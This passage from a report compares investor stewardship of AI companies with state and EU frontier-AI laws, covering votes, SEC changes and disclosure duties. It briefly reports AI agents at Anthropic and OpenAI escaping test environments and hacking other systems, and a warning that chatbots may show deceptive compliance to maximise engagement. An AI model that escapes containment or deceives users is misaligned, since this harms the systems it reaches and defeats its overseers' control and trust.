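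The managers do oppose company boards when they think shareholders' own rights are at stake. Many investors think shareholders lose protection when a company moves its legal home from Delaware to Nevada. Cooley looked at companies' 2024 and 2025 proposals to make this move and found that BlackRock supported 25% of them, Vanguard 17% and State Street none.

The equal-voting proposal at Alphabet fits this pattern. BlackRock held about 2.5% of all Alphabet's votes, or roughly 9% of the outside votes cast. If outside support was close to 96%, BlackRock must have cast most of its votes in favour. Equal voting would give BlackRock more influence over Alphabet, whereas a report on training data would give it only more information.

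### The ESG backlash

The political reaction against ESG investing has changed rules as well as attitudes. Zepralka and colleagues describe several steps, beginning in February 2025, when SEC staff withdrew guidance that had favoured shareholders who file proposals. The staff also changed their guidance for investors who hold more than 5% of a company. These investors can file a short disclosure form only if they aren't trying to influence control of the company, and the new guidance cast doubt on whether they could press management for changes and still use that form. As a result, many index managers changed how they engage with companies.

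In November 2025 SEC staff also stopped reviewing most companies' requests to exclude shareholder proposals. Until then, a company that wanted to leave a proposal off its ballot usually asked the staff to confirm that it had legal grounds. The staff said they lacked resources after a government shutdown and had already published plenty of guidance. Companies still had to give notice of an exclusion but did not need the SEC's agreement.

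Most companies did not exclude many more proposals than before, perhaps because they feared lawsuits. Amazon is an exception. In 2025 it tried to exclude twelve proposals, SEC staff agreed on only five, and four of the twelve reached the ballot. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none reached the ballot. ICCR's *Amazon Vote on Directors (Patricia Stonesifer)* (2026) argued that the board's governance committee was mainly to blame for omitting proposals and that the board had failed to engage properly with their sponsors, but shareholders re-elected all eleven directors.

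In December 2025 President Trump ordered the SEC to review its rules on firms that advise investors on how to vote, accusing the firms of promoting "radical politically-motivated agendas". A month later a senior SEC official questioned whether a fund manager that routinely follows an adviser's standard recommendations is meeting its duty to clients. Texas lawmakers have also sought to regulate these firms through Senate Bill 2337.

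This could matter for AI proposals because proposals get much more support when an adviser backs them. According to Cooley, social proposals averaged 34% support in 2026 when Institutional Shareholder Services backed them and 10% when it didn't. Some of that gap must exist because the adviser backs better proposals, rather than because of its influence.

The total number of shareholder proposals fell 17%, from 951 in 2025 to about 789 in 2026. But AI proposals rose slightly, so the backlash hasn't yet kept the subject off ballots. The backlash may help explain the weak support, because the guidance of February 2025 came before that spring's annual meetings, when average support at the three technology companies fell most. The SEC's withdrawal from reviewing exclusions came too late to have caused that drop. Investors haven't moved to the critics' side either, since proposals from opponents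 of ESG averaged only 5% support across the market in 2026.

The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) proposes to abolish the federal rule that gives shareholders access to a company's ballot, leaving the matter to state law and each company's governing documents. The proposal would also give companies more freedom to vote shareholders' proxies on resolutions raised only at the meeting, though shareholders could opt out. If the SEC adopts it, a company whose founders control its governing documents may be able to keep AI resolutions off the ballot.

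Critics argue that these campaigns use other people's savings for political ends. SEC commissioner Hester Peirce wants a resolution's sponsors to have a meaningful stake in the company, and doesn't want investors to pay for fights over proposals that aren't meant to increase its value. All shareholders do bear the cost of answering a resolution, including those who think it is pointless. Shareholders who own only one company also have a fair complaint if universal owners, who hold shares across the whole market, ask it to give up profit.

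Sponsors reply that they are asking about financial risks. SHARE pointed to Alphabet's own warning that AI could expose it to lawsuits and regulatory action. Vancity Investment Management, which filed the misinformation proposal, listed lawsuits against Google in Delaware, Minnesota, Washington and Brazil over false statements by its AI. The campaign group As You Sow asked Amazon in *Vote Yes* (2026) how it would keep its existing climate promises while building data centres that need far more energy.

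The sponsors have the better argument on proposals like these, because losing a lawsuit or breaking a public promise can harm a company's shareholders. But another report may not reduce that risk, and neither side has good evidence of how AI proposals affect returns.

### Can a losing vote still move a board?

A board can ignore a failed resolution, but it may prefer to make a concession before the next vote. Alphabet appears at first to have done this when it set up a Risk and Compliance Committee of independent directors in October 2025. In 2026 its board cited the committee as a reason to reject SHARE's proposal on AI oversight. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats this as the one case in which a proposal influenced the company, with the effect coming before the vote.

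According to court records, the committee instead came from a lawsuit. Two US public pension funds, one for police and firefighters in Detroit and one for employees of Bucks County, Pennsylvania, had sued Alphabet's directors and officers for failing to prevent breaches of antitrust law. They began by demanding internal board documents in 2021. Under the settlement, Alphabet agreed to create the committee, improve its compliance systems and spend $500 million on them over ten years. Scott+Scott represented the pension funds and had an interest in claiming credit, but its *Co-Lead Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2025) quotes the defendants' own lawyer telling the judge that "the committee is a hundred percent this lawsuit".

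Unlike an advisory vote, the settlement binds Alphabet. Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025) reports that the judge entered a final judgment in October 2025 and kept the power to enforce it. The founders' voting control didn't protect the directors, because the claim rested on the directors' legal duties rather than on shareholder votes.

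Few AI campaigns could copy this method. The pension funds could argue that Google had broken the law, and they drew on more than 1.1 million pages that the company had already given to the Texas attorney general. Shareholders who think a company is developing AI carelessly, but legally, cannot make that argument. The new committee covers legal, regulatory and operational risks in general, and AI only "as needed".

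The reorganisation may even have undone the change that followed EOS's 2020 campaign, when the audit committee's duties were widened. SHARE says that Alphabet removed civil and human rights from the committee charters in October 2025, the month it created the new committee. The board's reply did not deny this, but said that the full board oversees the human rights risks of AI and that broad charters let the committees respond flexibly. If SHARE is right, the change at Alphabet that EOS can best claim credit for lasted just under five years.

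## How does investor pressure compare with regulation of frontier developers?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These laws cover dangers that EOS's requests leave out, such as a model that helps someone build a weapon, and they also apply to developers whose shareholders have little or no say. But the New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until January 2027, and the EU has only recently gained the power to fine these developers.

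### Which companies can each one reach?

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has raised its money privately, and EOS's clients have no votes there as long as its shares are not publicly traded.

Private backers have more influence than shareholders in listed companies because they negotiate before they invest. They can ask for a board seat, a veto over certain decisions, regular access to internal figures, or the right to pay in instalments as the company meets agreed conditions. A large corporate partner may also supply the developer's computing power on certain conditions. In October 2025, for example, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built artificial general intelligence. Some of Microsoft's commercial rights depended on the outcome. A pension fund that buys listed shares can't bargain in this way, because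 it gets the same terms as every other buyer and usually pays another shareholder rather than the company. But private backers negotiate these rights mainly to protect their money, and may never use them to make a model safer.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed to go public on 26 October 2026, but a listing would give outside shareholders almost no control. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026) reports that a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote. They could therefore defeat a resolution on AI safety even if every other shareholder supported it.

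The founders' control at Alphabet and Meta depends on the high-vote shares they own, but Anthropic's founders can give away their equity and keep the vote. They lose it only after the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. This structure would leave pension funds with little influence, but it also shields Anthropic from shareholders who want it to move faster, which could make the company safer if the trustees and founders are careful.

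The state laws apply regardless of who owns the developer. Most duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), uses the same thresholds. New York will also require privately held developers to tell the state who owns 5% or more of them. The EU's AI Act covers developers anywhere in the world that offer general-purpose models in the EU.

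Investors can still put pressure on many companies that these laws don't cover. The Canadian banks that published AI principles after talks with EOS have no duties under SB 53, because they don't train frontier models.

### What does each one require?

The full text of EOS's 2025 principles is more demanding than the summary. Federated Hermes suggests that companies have their AI systems independently audited and tie executives' pay to digital governance targets. Its examples of no-go areas include misleading users into believing that an AI tool is human. It also wants companies to plan for unlikely cyberattacks with extreme consequences, and to keep testing for risks to children after they release a product.

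But even the full text contains no request that developers test for dangerous capabilities, contain models during testing, or report when a model escapes their control. In their article on child safety, Teverson and Pandit do warn that advanced chatbots "may exhibit deceptive compliance to maximise engagement". They describe training models to reason about ethics as one way to reduce that risk, but they don't ask companies to do it.

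The state laws focus on these dangers. California's law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. New York uses the same definition.

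| | EOS's principles | California | New York | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | No request | Publish a framework with thresholds, and summarise test results for each new model | Same as California | Evaluate models, including by trying to make them misbehave |
| Incident reports | Only for serious breaches of cybersecurity | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" |
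| Outside checks | Independent audits suggested | Explain the use of outside assessors; no compulsory audit | Same as California | The European Commission can evaluate a model |
| Maximum fine | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU duties in the table apply to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The 7% fine that EOS mentions to companies is the maximum for banned uses of AI, such as certain kinds of facial recognition. The maximum for developers of general-purpose models is 3%.

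Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

California and New York let each developer write its own framework. The developer decides which capabilities count as dangerous and what to do about them, much as EOS lets companies choose their own no-go areas. But a large developer must follow its framework, and the state's attorney general can sue if it doesn't. It can weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Google had no such legal duty when it deleted its list of no-go areas in 2025. Neither state requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model.

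### What can investors and regulators find out?

EOS learns what a company chooses to tell it. In its 2025 talks with Apple and Meta about children, it had no right to inspect a model or see test results. US securities rules also generally bar a listed company from giving selected shareholders information that could move its share price unless they agree to keep it confidential.

Regulators can require developers to disclose information. Large developers in California must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months, and this can cover unreleased models. California also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general. New York will require similar summaries, but its final law leaves out the whistleblower protections and outside audits that were in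 earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The European Commission has the strongest powers of the three, since it can demand documents and seek access to the model itself.

Shareholders can use some of what developers now have to publish. For each new frontier model, a large developer must summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. An investor could compare the thresholds at two listed developers and ask why one's are looser. Both states also ban materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The ban isn't limited to published documents, so it may cover what a developer tells EOS in a private meeting.

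The most sensitive information stays with the state, however. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from public records requests, and developers can redact trade secrets from what they publish. From January 2027 California will produce an annual report on incidents, but only with anonymised and combined figures, so a shareholder could not tell from it which company had lost control of a model. Neither law counts a fall in a company's share price as property damage towards the $1 billion threshold, so they do not treat investors' losses as the harm to prevent.

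More disclosure could even make shareholder resolutions harder to win. Alphabet's board already answers requests for reports on AI by pointing to what the company publishes, and that answer will be more persuasive when the law requires the company to publish more.

### Penalties and enforcement

Investors can threaten to vote against a director, while regulators can threaten to fine the company. A $1 million state fine is only 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that barely meets the $500 million test, and 0.002% for one with revenue of $50 billion. The EU could fine the larger company up to $1.5 billion under its 3% ceiling. In California only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, and the New York law gives private parties no right to sue over violations. A pension fund therefore can't use either law to collect damages when a developer breaks its own framework.

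These powers have produced few visible results. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force. California's law has applied since January 2026, but confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether developers are reporting incidents as they should.

The European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers only since 2 August 2026. Its first big test concerns Anthropic and OpenAI, which both disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

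The investigations might not lead to a penalty. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. Even so, the Commission has already asked two companies about containment, and EOS's clients have had no votes to cast at either one.

### How well does each survive political change?

The ESG backlash affects EOS less than it affects the large US fund managers, because most of EOS's clients are in Europe. But EOS needs those managers' support to win a shareholder vote at a company like Amazon. *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), a brief from the US shareholder campaign group Majority Action, found those managers "noticeably silent" on AI. They had published no frameworks for reducing AI risks in their portfolios, even as some were handing voting decisions to their own AI systems.

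Laws are harder to undo than a company's promises, but politicians can weaken them before they take effect. New York's amendment to the RAISE Act cut the maximum fines by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Before the amendment, a developer could have been fined up to $10 million for its first violation and $30 million for any later one.

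The federal government could weaken the state laws further. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation, the National Law Review reported. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress can pre-empt one, and under its own terms SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. In June 2026 Trump signed another order, which set up a framework for developers to work with the government before releasing a model. The framework is voluntary, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026), and a later president could revoke the order.

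Some members of Congress want stricter rules. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three has passed, and none would override stronger state laws.

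### Can investors help to make the rules?

Investors can ask for something before a legislature requires it. EOS published its first expectations on AI in 2019, five years before the EU adopted the AI Act. Voluntary practice can also become the model for a law. The California Legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks. It made the practice compulsory because not all of them gave consistent and sufficient information. But EOS had not asked for frameworks on catastrophic risk, so it deserves little credit for that step.

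Investors can also work across borders. EOS asked companies in the United States, China and Japan similar questions about children, and no regulator has authority over all of those companies in every market. EOS notes in its principles that financial firms sometimes follow the strictest rules of any country where they operate, and it draws a parallel with AI. If a developer did the same, an EU rule could protect users in countries with no AI law.

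EOS now plans to put more effort into regulation. Kamhi wrote in March 2026 that the year would bring a "material shift" towards system-wide problems, and named AI as one of the three trends that matter most. He wants investors to work with policymakers to protect consumers, employees and citizens as AI changes industries. He raises concerns about jobs, privacy and consumer rights, but doesn't mention catastrophic risks.

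This work can affect rules that apply to many companies at once. In November 2025 the International Accounting Standards Board published examples of how companies should report climate risks in their accounts, after EOS and other investors asked for clarity. Most countries base their accounting standards on the board's. EOS has no comparable result on AI. Federated Hermes counted 236 public-policy interactions in 2025, but its regional highlights for the year do not mention an AI law.

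EOS's most specific policy work on AI is its reply, described in 2026, to a UK government consultation on children's online safety. EOS supported a minimum age of 15 or 16 for social media and wanted the age at which children can consent to the use of their data raised to 16. It also supported age limits on livestreaming, contact with strangers and designs that encourage compulsive use. For AI chatbots, it recommended restricting particular features rather than barring children, so they could still use chatbots to learn.

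Some of these rules could reduce social media companies' user numbers and advertising revenue, so EOS's reply is good evidence that investors will sometimes support limits on companies they own. EOS argued that the limits would also reduce the companies' legal risks. But its reply was only one contribution to the consultation and doesn't show that EOS changed government policy.

Investors have weaker reasons to support rules that would slow AI development. Suppose AI companies make up 20% of a pension fund's shares, and a new safety rule lowers their value by 5%. The fund loses 1% of its total value, so it gains overall only if the rule raises the value of its other holdings by more than 1.25%, perhaps by preventing cyberattacks on them. A fund that expects AI to make those holdings more profitable may doubt that the rule would help them that much, and could reasonably oppose it even though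 the fund owns a share of the whole economy.

The companies these funds own also pay for lobbying. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 lists Anthropic as a supporter, but the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed it unless legislators amended it. EOS writes that investors are "typically absent" from policy debates, where companies and their lawyers are more active.

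Shareholders could narrow that gap by asking companies about their trade groups. EOS already wants companies to disclose their lobbying on AI and to show that it matches their stated principles. It could ask, for instance, why Alphabet, which publishes its own safety framework, belongs to a group that opposed a law requiring one. EOS has not reported asking any company that question about SB 53 or the RAISE Act.
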